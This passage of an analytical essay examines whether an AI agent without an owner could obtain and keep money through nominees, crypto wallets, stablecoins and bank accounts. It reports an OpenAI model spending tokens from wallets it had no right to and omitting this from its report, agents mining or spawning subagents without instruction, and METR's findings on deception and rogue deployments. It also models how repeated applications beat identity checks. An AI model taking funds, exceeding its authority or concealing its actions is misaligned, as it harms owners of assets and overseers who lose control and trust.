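The nominee could also go to the authorities. An agent that threatened to expose her would risk losing its own bank account, and she might expect lenient treatment for coming forward first. Professional nominees are probably less likely to steal, since they have a business to protect. But licensed firms must find out who their clients are, so the most trustworthy nominees are also the most likely to refuse an agent with no owner.

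### Pay, deception and repeated dealing

Regular pay gives a nominee a reason not to take the money they hold for an agent. The pay an agent would need to offer depends on how long the nominee expects the arrangement to last. Suppose that each month there is a 2% chance it ends even if the nominee takes nothing, for example because the bank closes the account. It would then last 50 months on average, and a nominee paid $500 a month could expect $25,000 in total. A nominee who cared only about money would take the balance once it exceeded that amount.

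More generally, if the monthly chance of the arrangement ending is *q* and the balance is *B*, the monthly payment has to be at least *q* × *B*. For Dana's $200,000, with *q* at 2%, the payment is $4,000 a month, or 24% of the fund every year, which few honest investments earn. With *q* at 0.5%, it falls to $1,000 a month, or 6% a year, which a successful business could afford. The calculation leaves out tax, interest and the nominee's conscience, but it shows why a nominee who is good enough for passing on wages may be a poor choice for guarding savings, since the fee has to grow with the fund.

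Spreading the money among several nominees wouldn't reduce the total fee. Ten nominees holding $20,000 each would require $400 a month apiece, which is the same $4,000 in total. Spreading the money would limit the loss if one nominee stole, but more people could report the arrangement. If each of the ten had a 5% chance of doing so in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would report it would be about 40%.

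Many people would not steal even when they could profit from it. Criminals rely on relatives as front men partly because affection and family pressure can enforce an arrangement that courts won't. Some people already feel attached to a chatbot, and such a person might guard an agent's money without pay. This loyalty could be worth more to the agent than any fee it could afford, but it would be hard to identify in advance and might not last if the police questioned the person.

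An agent could instead deceive a nominee into believing that it is a human employer. The FBI separates money mules who don't know that they are part of a crime from those who ignore warning signs and those who take part knowingly, and a deceived nominee would belong to the first group. They might not take the money for fear of a lawsuit, although the agent could never bring one. But the deception has to last as long as the company exists, through tax bills, questions from the bank and requests to meet. A nominee who discovers the truth learns that nobody can sue them for keeping the money, and has a good reason to tell the authorities that they were deceived.

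Repeated dealing best protects an agent from theft when little is at stake at any one time. A nominee who passes on $2,000 a week has little to gain by stealing one payment and losing the job, and the agent can stop sending work after the first theft. The North Korean schemes handled wages this way. But the agent still needs somewhere to keep the money once the nominee has passed it on, and a building or a long-term investment would stay in the name of the nominee's company for years.

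## Holding money in cryptocurrency wallets

A nominee can take an agent's savings because the nominee legally owns the company that holds them. A self-custodied cryptocurrency wallet isn't in anyone's name. An agent can create one, receive money into it and spend from it without applying to anyone. But most of what people usually call capital is not on a blockchain, and to buy it an agent will normally have to deal with businesses that ask who it is.

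### A key instead of a name

A wallet is a pair of linked numbers, a secret key and a public key. The secret key is a very large random number. A standard calculation turns it into the public key, which is used to derive the wallet's address. The calculation is practically impossible to reverse, so the holder can publish the address without revealing the secret key. To send tokens, a program uses the secret key to sign an instruction to pay them to another address. The computers that maintain the blockchain check that the signature matches the address and that the address has enough tokens, and neither check requires a name.

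A wallet's private key is just a random number, which any program can generate, so an agent can make a wallet in a fraction of a second, or make thousands. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao et al., 2026) contrasts wallets with bank accounts, which depend on a verified identity. Safety researchers have tested whether AI models can set up a bitcoin wallet, as part of evaluating whether the models could sustain themselves.

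Some products sold as wallets are custodial, meaning that a company keeps the secret key and moves the tokens on its customer's instructions, much as a bank would. An agent with a custodial wallet therefore depends on a company that can cut it off. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) note in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* that companies providing wallets for agents commonly hold their users' funds and top up the wallets from a single treasury.

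Even in a self-custodied wallet, the key has to be stored somewhere, and whoever runs the agent's computer can usually copy it. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the two fields, rejects the common claim that a wallet makes an agent autonomous. A wallet lets the agent pay without waiting for approval, but the agent's operator can still shut down the model or the server. Some developers run agents on secure hardware designed to hide the key from the operator, which protects the money better than the agent because the operator can still switch the machine off.

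Mistakes and thefts are usually permanent because no bank can reverse the payment. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (Marino and Juels, 2025) describes an agent called Lobstar Wilde that meant to tip someone $100 but sent tokens worth $450,000. An attacker tricked another agent, AIxbt, into sending $100,000 of ether.

### Control and ownership

Having the key gives an agent technical control over the tokens but doesn't make the agent their owner. The 2022 amendments to the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law on commercial transactions that US states adopt, added rules for cryptocurrency and similar assets. Under these rules, a person has "control" of a token if they have the exclusive power to transfer it and can identify themselves as having that power. They can identify themselves with a cryptographic key instead of a name, but only a person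 can have control in the legal sense. A thief who has the key doesn't own the tokens, although someone who later buys them in good faith can often keep them.

The UK's Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025 removed a doubt about whether tokens can be property, but it didn't change who can own property.

Tokens in an agent's wallet therefore belong to its principal, as goods would. If it has no principal, their ownership is as uncertain as that of any goods it holds. (An unregistered DAO has a similar problem, because its code controls a treasury that the law may treat as its members' property.)

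A court officer can carry away a machine but can't move tokens without the key. A judge can order a person to hand over the key and jail them for refusing, but can't do this to a program. Someone with an excellent legal claim to the tokens might therefore never recover them.

### Truth Terminal

The best-known case of an AI system with its own wallet is Truth Terminal, a chatbot that Andy Ayrey created and connected to an account on X. In July 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in bitcoin, according to Arkham (2024), a blockchain analysis company. Truth Terminal later promoted GOAT, a joke token based on an internet meme. Marino and Juels report that this raised the value of the GOAT in its wallet to over $1 million.

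Truth Terminal did not have independent control of the money in its wallet. ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal Founder* reports a post in which Ayrey said that he managed the wallet himself, would transfer it to a trust or similar legal entity, and would leave the holdings alone until there was a transparent way of making decisions. In January 2025, he announced a foundation to manage the wallet and the project's intellectual property, according to ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal established a foundation and completed off-exchange trading of FARTCOIN* (2025). He described this as a short-term arrangement and hoped to eventually make Truth Terminal an autonomous entity.

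CryptoRank, a cryptocurrency data site, adds that lawyers looked for a way to assign the assets to Truth Terminal without leaving Ayrey with a disproportionately large tax bill. If that is right, the lawyers were worried that the law would treat the chatbot's assets as Ayrey's.

Truth Terminal's fortune was also smaller than it looked, because a joke token's price depends on continued attention and selling a large holding quickly would push the price down. The case is good evidence that an AI system can persuade strangers to send it money, which no identity requirement prevents. But a human held the keys and then a foundation took over, so it is poor evidence that an AI system can keep and invest capital without a human.

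### Receiving tokens and paying other wallets

Suppose an agent with no owner sells small programs for $2,000 a month in dollar-pegged stablecoins. A customer with a self-custodied wallet can pay the agent directly. No identified business has to approve that payment or the agent's payments to other wallets. If the customer pays from an account at an exchange, the exchange has to know who the customer is and may ask about the recipient.

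An agent can also get tokens without a customer, for example by mining cryptocurrency, which earns coins in return for computing work. Marino and Juels mention that Alibaba researchers were surprised to find one of their agents mining without any human instruction.

In November 2026 a developer called Vechen claimed to have seen an AI agent open a new cryptocurrency wallet for itself. According to OhmyNews' *'사용자 사망' 알리자, AI가 가장 먼저 한 행동... 섬뜩했다*, he told several AI models that their owner had died and that they needed nobody's permission. One of them, Google's Gemini 4 Neon, checked the bank balance and the date its subscription would run out, opened the wallet and sent about 40 subordinate agents to enter online contests for AI systems. It won around $5 in 30 hours.

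Nobody appears to have verified this account. Vechen had connected the model to his own software, which let it schedule its work and edit its code. It is also unclear how the experiment ended. OhmyNews reports that the agent stopped when Vechen cut off its internet and cloud access, but his statement in English that "none of it worked" could mean that the cuts failed to stop it. Opening the wallet is the least surprising part of the story. Five dollars in 30 hours is about 17 cents an hour, which would hardly cover the cost of running one agent, let alone 40.

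### Paying for online services

Qu and colleagues report that some sellers of cloud computing and access to language models accept cryptocurrency. Identity requirements for these purchases depend on the seller. One hosting company may require only payment in tokens, while another may also require an account in a verified name.

Several companies have built payment systems for software to use. The most widely used is x402, which Coinbase, a US cryptocurrency exchange, launched in May 2025. It is named after code 402, "Payment Required", which the web's designers reserved in the 1990s but almost nobody used. When a program requests something from a website, such as a search result, the website returns code 402 and a price. The program repeats the request with a signed permission to take that amount from its wallet. A business called a facilitator checks the permission, submits the payment to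 the blockchain and covers the network's fee, and the website delivers the result.

The buyer doesn't need an account or a name, but a facilitator could refuse to process payments from a particular wallet. Ling and colleagues found that one facilitator handled about 64% of x402 payments on Base, a blockchain that Coinbase runs, and that payments on Solana, another blockchain, were similarly concentrated.

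The blockchain analysis firm Chainalysis found that 87% of x402 payments on Base were for 10 cents or less, and that the largest category was paying to use language models, according to FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026). Other counts come from the academics Ling and colleagues, Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up*, and Hodge's *Who's Actually Paying?* (2026), written for the blockchain analysis company TRM Labs.

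| Count | What it covers | Payments | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ling and colleagues | Base, September 2025 to June 2026 | 136.7 million | $44.1 million |
| Hodge | Base, Solana and Polygon, May 2025 to September 2026 | 198.9 million | $52.7 million |
| Chainalysis, as reported by FintecDaily | Base, Solana and others, to September 2026 | Over 165 million | Over $50 million |
| Visa | All x402 payments since May 2025, after adjustment | 109.6 million | $15.0 million |

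The totals differ because the blockchains, periods and filters differ. A bigger problem is that most of these payments probably aren't independent purchases.

### How much of it is real

Ling and colleagues traced where each wallet's money came from and where it went. They classed 21% of the payments on Base, which made up 54% of the value, as fictitious because the money provably went nowhere. Three wallets made about 27 million payments almost entirely to themselves, and all three stopped within the same two seconds on 28 November 2025.

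Another 64% of the payments stayed within a group of linked wallets. In the largest group, a funder put in $10,000 and divided it among 337 wallets, in amounts of $40 or $50. The wallets made 31.6 million payments to a single address, which received a total of $415,765 and sent 98% of it back to the funder. The same money must have circulated many times. Ling and colleagues don't claim that all payments within linked groups are fake, because a company that holds wallets for real customers could produce a similar pattern.

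Ling and colleagues conclude that independent purchases were worth between $188,000 and $20.3 million. The lower figure counts only money that sellers listed in the system's public catalogue received from outside their own groups of wallets. The upper figure includes everything the researchers couldn't prove fictitious. Inflating the number of payments is cheap because the facilitators cover the fees, which the researchers estimate came to about $356,000 for all 136.7 million payments.

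To estimate how much of the spending came from AI agents, Hodge first removed self-payments, bulk payments from one or two buyers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which left $25.6 million. He estimated that 0.6% to 7.5% of this came from agents, or roughly $154,000 to $1.9 million over 16 months. The stricter estimate counts only wallets that paid varying amounts over several months and either paid more than one seller or appear in a public register of agents. Hodge concedes that this may leave out agents that buy the same thing repeatedly, so the true figure could be higher.

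None of this shows how many agents act without an owner, because a payment looks the same on the blockchain whether it comes from a company's agent, an escaped one or an ordinary script. Agents can declare an owner in a public register, but this is voluntary, nobody verifies it, and most participants don't do it. The counts do suggest that agents, owned or not, spent little through x402 in 2026. Hodge estimates about $5,000 to $11,000 a month. These counts exclude ordinary transfers between wallets, which agents can also use to pay.

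### Converting tokens into bank money

The agent would normally first have to identify itself at an off-ramp, such as an exchange that swaps customers' tokens for dollars. In the United States, these exchanges must register with FinCEN and verify their customers' identities. The federal rule that requires banks to identify a company's control person doesn't cover most cryptocurrency exchanges, but large exchanges generally ask companies about their owners and managers anyway. The dollars then need to go into a bank account, so the agent would also face a bank's KYC check. A human could cash out for the agent instead, but this carries the same risks as using any other nominee.

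Exchanges also have to pass on the names of the sender and recipient when they send tokens to each other. Banks have long had to do this for wire transfers, and in 2019 the FATF extended this "travel rule" to cryptocurrency businesses. The US version applies to transfers of $3,000 or more. The European Union's has applied to transfers of any size since 30 December 2024. If a transfer of more than €1,000 goes to or from a self-custodied wallet, a European exchange must also assess whether its customer owns or controls the wallet.

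The travel rule applies only to businesses, so nobody has to collect the sender's and recipient's names when money moves directly between two self-custodied wallets. The rule therefore does little to stop an agent from trading with other wallet holders, but it makes it harder to send the money to an exchange without giving a name.

Licensing makes these duties easier to enforce. Under the EU's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA), exchanges need authorisation, and the last transitional period for existing firms ended on 1 July 2026. Marino and Juels note that some exchanges elsewhere enforce identity checks poorly, but they don't estimate how often the checks fail.

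### Freezing stablecoins

An agent that keeps its savings in a stablecoin still depends on the company that issues the coin. Hodge found that 99.6% of the money paid through x402 was in USDC, a stablecoin issued by the American company Circle. Circle can put a wallet's address on a blocklist, and the agent then can't move the USDC there even though it still has the key.

The GENIUS Act, which Congress passed in July 2025, requires stablecoin issuers to be able to seize, freeze or destroy their tokens, or block their transfer, under a lawful order. Issuers must also keep reserves to match the tokens they issue and run anti-money-laundering programmes. The act takes effect no later than 18 January 2027. In the EU, MiCA has required stablecoin issuers to be authorised since June 2024.

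An order under the GENIUS Act has to specify the tokens or accounts to be blocked, so it may be the best legal tool against an agent with no owner. Authorities must find a person before they can sue, but they could have an agent's tokens frozen if they knew only its wallet address. The act also requires such an order to be open to review or appeal. An agent couldn't appeal by itself, so a mistaken freeze might be permanent unless a human came forward to claim the money.

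Neither law requires every stablecoin holder to identify themselves to the issuer. Circle checks the customers who buy USDC from it or redeem it for dollars, but most other holders get their tokens from someone else and never deal with Circle. An agent that collected lawful payments and attracted no complaints could hold USDC for years without anyone having a reason to freeze it. But if Circle's own customers stopped accepting the agent's tokens, the agent could not redeem them itself.

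An agent could hold bitcoin or ether, which have no issuer that can freeze them. But their prices can fall by half within a year. An agent that owes $1,000 a month for servers would have to either risk losing much of its money's value or hold a currency that its issuer can freeze.

### The Bybit theft

The theft from the exchange Bybit gives an idea of how much authorities and companies can recover when they know exactly which tokens to look for. On 21 February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion, mostly in ether. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea. Bybit offered rewards for help tracing the money, and its chief executive, Ben Zhou, published regular updates.

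On 20 March he reported that 88.87% of the stolen funds were still traceable, 7.59% had "gone dark" and 3.54% were frozen. By 21 April, 68.57% were traceable, 27.59% had gone dark and 3.84% were frozen. He put the total at $1.4 billion, so by then about $960 million was traceable, $386 million had gone dark and $54 million was frozen. In one month, investigators lost track of another fifth of the money, while the frozen share grew by only 0.3 percentage points.

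These are the victim's own figures, and they cover only the first two months. "Traceable" means that investigators could still see which addresses held the money, not that anyone could take it back. Most of the money was traceable but could not be frozen, because a freeze generally requires a business that controls the tokens, such as an exchange or a stablecoin issuer.

The thieves had a government's help, so an AI agent might do worse. But a large company and the FBI were trying to recover the stolen money, while an agent that earned its tokens honestly would have no victim trying to recover them. The case is therefore good evidence that a wallet can keep a very large sum out of a court's reach for months, though it doesn't show how easily the holder could convert that sum into anything else.

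### Buying registered assets

Suppose an AI agent has saved $400,000 in stablecoins and finds a homeowner willing to accept them. The agent can transfer them without a bank, but it would need a company to take the deed, and someone would have to form that company. In England, the estate agent would also have to identify the buyer. If the homeowner wanted to convert the stablecoins to dollars, they would have to use an exchange, which might well ask where the $400,000 had come from. An AI agent that avoids converting the stablecoins may only leave the seller to answer such questions, and a careful seller would want to know the answers before agreeing to the sale.

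Putting shares or government bonds on a blockchain doesn't necessarily remove the identity check. For example, BlackRock's BUIDL fund, which invests mainly in US government debt, issues its shares as tokens, but investors can transfer them only to approved wallets. Tokens that anyone can hold are mostly cryptocurrencies or claims on blockchain-based lending and trading programs.

### How much is useful without an off-ramp?

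An agent that mainly needs computing power may never have to move its funds off the blockchain, as a thief who wants a house eventually must. Marino and Juels argue that access to cryptocurrency should count as a dangerous capability, because tokens are so easy to exchange for goods and services that acquiring them is nearly the same as acquiring resources. This is fairly convincing for computing, data and online work by people who accept tokens, but much less so for land, machinery or shares, which usually only a legal person can hold.

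Even an agent that buys only computing has to earn enough to pay for it. Qu and colleagues set out the condition as

E[*R*] ≥ *C*<sub>inf</sub> + *C*<sub>tool</sub> + *C*<sub>cloud</sub> + *C*<sub>tx</sub> + *C*<sub>retry</sub>

where E[*R*] is the agent's expected revenue over some period, such as a week. The costs on the right are for running the model, outside tools, servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. They cite an agent that earned about $200 in a week by publishing more than 2,000 blog posts, and a different system that could run for about a dollar an hour. At that price, a week of continuous running costs $168, so the blogging agent would have $32 left for everything else.

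More capable agents should earn more, but much online income comes through platforms that pay only named account holders. The blogging agent earned its $200 through such a platform. An agent without an owner could sell only to customers willing to pay a wallet directly, and would compete for them against agents whose owners can also take cards and bank transfers.

An AI agent would also find it harder to earn a return on savings held in a wallet. The GENIUS Act forbids issuers to pay interest on stablecoins, so $100,000 of them left in a wallet would lose about $3,000 in buying power in a year of 3% inflation. Lending programs on blockchains may pay interest without requiring a name, but a fault in the code can wipe out a deposit.

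A few thousand dollars would probably be useful to an agent that transacted only on the blockchain, since it could pay for months of computing. A few hundred thousand might also be useful, if enough sellers accepted large orders from an unnamed customer. Beyond that, the agent would have no good way to invest a growing share of its tokens. A wallet can hold a billion dollars, but an agent that wanted its own data centre would still need a company to sign for the land and power.

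## How the requirements work together against repeated attempts

An AI agent that wants land or a power supply, not just tokens, needs a company, a tax number and usually a bank account. Each of these requires passing a check that lets some unsuitable applicants through, and software can reapply far more easily than a person can. A simple model helps show how much protection the checks give together. Its probabilities and incomes are illustrative, because there are no good measurements of how often an AI agent would pass.

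### The chance of at least one success

Suppose an agent applies in the name of an invented person. It has a 50% chance of getting a company, then a 20% chance of getting a tax number and a 10% chance of getting a bank account. If the checks are independent, the chance of passing all three, *q*, is the product of the chances at each:

*q* = 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.01, or 1%

An agent that tried once would almost certainly fail. Over *n* independent attempts, though, the chance of at least one success is

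1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>

With *q* at 1%, the agent has an even chance of success after 69 attempts and about a 95% chance after 300. If banks became twice as strict, *q* would fall to 0.5%, but the agent could still reach a 95% chance with about 600 attempts.

The formula also assumes that a rejected applicant starts over. But a company that one bank turns away still has its certificate and tax number when it applies to another. If the agent could repeat each stage separately, it would need on average two applications for the company, five for the tax number and ten for the bank account. That is 17 applications in total, compared with about 160 if it started over after every rejection. Multiplying the pass rates therefore overstates how well the checks stop an applicant that keeps what it has already obtained.

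Fees and limits on the number of applications matter more to an applicant that keeps retrying than to an ordinary one. An email enquiry costs almost nothing, but states charge for every filing. If each attempt included a $100 filing fee, an agent that started over after each failure would spend $10,000 on average for one success.

### Shared databases and shared mistakes

Three hundred attempts rarely amount to 300 independent chances. Banks buy identity checks from some of the same suppliers, consult the same government records, and can look for faces, devices and addresses that turn up repeatedly. An invented person whose details don't match Social Security records will fail at every bank that checks those records. In the email experiment with company-formation firms, writing to more firms in Jersey would probably have achieved little, since none there offered an untraceable company. If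 300 attempts are equivalent to only 10 independent ones, the chance of at least one success falls from 95% to about 10%.

A common supplier makes a breach less likely but much larger, even if its checks are no stronger on average. Suppose every bank uses the same supplier's software, and there is a 10% chance that the software has a flaw the agent's documents happen to exploit. If the flaw exists, each attempt has a 10% chance of success, and otherwise every attempt fails. The average chance per attempt is still 1%, and the chance of any success in 300 attempts is about 10%. But an agent that succeeded would open about 30 accounts, compared with about three if the checks were independent. However, the supplier can also correct the flaw for all its customers at once.

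An attempt may also change the odds of success in later ones. If a bank reports a suspicious applicant and other banks see the report, the next application becomes harder. But British firms did not report most of the suspected money mules they dropped as customers. The agent may learn from a rejection too, which would improve its chances over time.

### One person who can pass every check

The product of the pass rates is most misleading when a willing human takes part. One person with genuine documents can sign the state filing, act as the responsible party for the tax number, serve as the control person for the bank account and sign a lease. If that person had a 90% chance of passing each of the three checks, *q* would be about 73% instead of 1%, and two attempts would give a 93% chance of success.

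The agent's main difficulty would then be finding the person. If 1% of the people it approached agreed, then by the same formula, 300 approaches would give a 95% chance of at least one acceptance. But if the agent asked openly and another 1% reported it to the police, the chance of at least one report would also be 95%. The North Korean schemes show that some people accept such offers, but not how many refused.

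Company registration, tax and banking requirements together give much less protection than three independent checks would, because all three depend largely on the same thing, a cooperative human.

### Losing the money later

Opening an account doesn't guarantee keeping it. Suppose an account receives $5,000 a month, and each month there is a 25% chance that the bank closes it and the authorities seize the balance. The account lasts four months on average (1 ÷ 0.25) and accumulates about $20,000. In general, the average amount accumulated is the monthly income divided by the monthly chance of loss.

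A constant risk of seizure limits large holdings much more than small ones. The account has a 75% chance of surviving one month, long enough to gather $5,000, but only a 3% chance of surviving the 12 months needed to gather $60,000. At a balance of $20,000, the expected monthly loss is $5,000, which cancels out the income. If the agent opened a new account immediately after every seizure, its average balance would stay around $20,000 however long it continued.

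To offset a 25% monthly risk of losing everything, the balance would have to be invested at an extraordinary return of about 33% a month. With a 1% monthly risk, it would have to earn about 1% a month, or nearly 13% a year, which a good business might manage.

These results depend heavily on the assumed risk, as the table shows for the same income of $5,000 a month.

| Monthly chance of closure and seizure | Average life of the account | Average amount gathered | Chance of lasting a year |
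|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4 months | $20,000 | 3% |
| 5% | 20 months | $100,000 | 54% |
| 2% | 50 months | $250,000 | 78% |
| 0.5% | 200 months | $1 million | 94% |

For an honest business, 25% probably overstates the monthly risk of losing the money, since a bank that closes an account usually returns the balance. If only one closure in five led to seizure, the risk would be 5%. Theft adds to this risk. In the AIxbt theft, according to Protos' *'AI' crypto trading agent, aixbt, hacked for $100K*, someone affiliated with the project said that an intruder had got into a dashboard and queued two malicious replies. If that is right, the attacker did not trick the software, and a more cautious agent would have lost the money anyway.

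The average risk can also hide large differences between accounts. Suppose half of all AI-run accounts have a 49% monthly chance of closure because they behave suspiciously, and the other half have a 1% chance because they look like ordinary businesses. The average chance at the start is still 25%, but the average account life rises from four months to 51, because the accounts that look ordinary last more than eight years on average. Closing accounts after they open therefore works much better against careless agents than against agents whose accounts look like ordinary businesses.

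Banks are also having trouble recognising AI agents in existing accounts. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported in October that agents the banks had not vetted were accessing US accounts. Customers had let most of them in by sharing a username and password, according to CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*, but some agents appeared to act without the customer's approval. One called a bank to complain without consulting the account holder. In Mother Jones' *Banks are struggling to protect customers from their own AI agents* (2026), a senior bank official said it was hard to tell an agent the customer had authorised from one that had gone rogue.

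Mother Jones also reports that JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup and Bank of America have responded by restricting automated access. These restrictions could interrupt an AI-run company's payments. They are less likely to reveal that no person runs the company, because they are based on how someone logs in, not on who makes the decisions.

### Spreading the money over many accounts

An agent might split its business among ten accounts that each receive $500 a month. With a 25% monthly risk of closure, each would collect $2,000 on average, so the total would still be $20,000. But if closures were independent, the chance of losing all ten accounts in the same month would be about one in a million, compared with 25% for a single account.

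The closures would probably not be independent, because an investigator could connect the accounts through transfers between them or a shared address or control person. Qu and colleagues describe a similar trade-off for agents that copy themselves. If all the copies use one wallet, whoever controls it can cut them all off by withdrawing the money. Separate wallets avoid this, but each copy then has to support itself.

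Accounts that close also need replacing. Ten accounts with a 25% monthly risk would lose 2.5 a month on average, and with *q* at 1% it would take 250 attempts to replace them. Qu and colleagues express the general condition as

λ<sub>spawn</sub> > λ<sub>takedown</sub>

where λ<sub>spawn</sub> is the rate at which new copies start and λ<sub>takedown</sub> is the rate at which somebody shuts them down. They have in mind copies on rented servers, which are easier to get than bank accounts, but the same arithmetic applies.

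Suppose each account supports one copy of the agent, and each copy tries to open further accounts. A copy that makes 30 attempts a month opens 0.3 accounts on average, slightly more than the 0.25 it can expect to lose, so the number of accounts grows by about 5% a month. With 20 attempts, the number shrinks by about 5% a month. Near the break-even point, a modest improvement in detection could decide whether the group of agents spreads or dies out. A growing group would also make more attempts each month, giving banks more chances to notice repeated names, faces and devices.

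### From small sums to market-moving wealth

An agent that holds only a few thousand or tens of thousands of dollars triggers few further checks. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the security of AI agents that trade and make payments, points out that US financial firms must report cash transactions above $10,000. This rule would rarely affect an online business, which seldom handles cash. Payment apps and online marketplaces report a seller to the IRS once the seller receives more than $20,000 in over 200 transactions in a year. An agent that spends its income on computing as it arrives also has little to seize.

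Raising business-scale capital, from several hundred thousand dollars to tens of millions, involves people who run checks to protect themselves. A bank that lends to a small company asks for its accounts and often for a personal guarantee, which makes a human liable for the debt. For most loans backed by the US Small Business Administration, everyone who owns at least 20% of the borrower has to give one. Landlords and insurers may also want to meet whoever is in charge. These checks are likely to be more thorough than a registry's, because a lender, landlord or insurer loses money if it gets them wrong.

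Some businesses also need permission to operate. A company that moves money for others generally has to register with FinCEN and get state licences. *SoK* warns that agents making financial transactions at scale could count as unregistered money services businesses, and notes that no jurisdiction licenses AI agents as financial institutions. An agent that invested only its own company's money would avoid this problem.

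It is hard to hold enough wealth to move markets, meaning billions of dollars, without being noticed. Besides the disclosure rule for large shareholders, US law generally requires a trader who buys and sells $20 million of listed shares in one day to register with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the markets regulator. Buyers often have to notify the competition authorities before an acquisition worth more than about $130 million, and say who ultimately controls the buyer. A company can make all these filings, but they draw the attention of regulators, journalists and competitors to whoever is behind it.

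The seizure model supports the same conclusion. With a 1% monthly risk of seizure, an agent would need an income of $10 million a month to hold $1 billion on average. A business of that size has employees, auditors and tax inspectors, and the agent would struggle to hide from all of them that no person owns or runs it. An AI agent is much more likely to influence wealth on this scale by managing money for human investors.

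### What AI agents have taken so far

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of an AI agent taking real money on its own initiative in 2025 or 2026. Mills told CBS News that the agents in US bank accounts were not emptying them. An agent at Alibaba did mine cryptocurrency without instructions, but it used computing power and did not take anyone's funds.

The closest known case involved tokens with no market value. On 26 June 2026 an internal OpenAI model was updating a cryptocurrency trading program on Sepolia, a network for testing software before it runs on the Ethereum blockchain. It needed test tokens to pay network fees. Engadget's *An OpenAI research agent 'stole' test Ethereum to finish a coding task* reports that OpenAI had not given the model a funded wallet or permission to spend from anyone else's. The model checked 362 addresses whose recovery phrases, a form of backup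 key, were public, found one with enough tokens, and spent them, reasoning that they were abandoned and worthless.

The case is a small example of repeated attempts overcoming a low success rate. The model found one usable wallet in 362, a rate below 0.3%, and it needed only one. But it faced no identity check, and it took the tokens to finish a task, with no sign that it wanted to keep a reserve. So while the case is good evidence that an agent may take funds it has no right to, it provides very little evidence about whether an agent could build up capital.

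METR's *Progress Report* (2026) supports a similar distinction. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, analysed in 2024 how such systems might replicate without permission. Between March and June 2026, it reported on the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their authority to complete them. But outside artificial scenarios, METR was "not aware of agents taking egregious actions to gain long-term power".

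In the same research, METR concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or protected it from a determined effort to shut it down. METR also found that the agents were much weaker at stealth and at anticipating opponents than at engineering, and submitting hundreds of false applications to banks would require both of those weaker skills. But METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months, and its findings predate the July break-in at Hugging Face. Those findings also concern developers' own computers, where staff can see much more of an agent's activity than a bank can.

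An agent that stayed hidden would also have to support itself. Qu and colleagues cite a 2025 test of freelance work in which one of the best agents then available completed only 2.5% of projects to a professional standard. Models have improved a great deal since, so the figure is a poor guide to what agents can earn now. Qu and colleagues add that an agent could support itself with one narrow line of work or with intermittent earnings.

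The lack of confirmed thefts is weak evidence that none has happened. The OpenAI model left the borrowed wallet out of its report on the task. Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s agent ran out of crypto while completing a task* says that OpenAI discovered the incident three months later, on 25 September, while reviewing the activity of older models. OpenAI could review a record of the model's reasoning, but the owner of an emptied wallet would see only that the tokens were gone.
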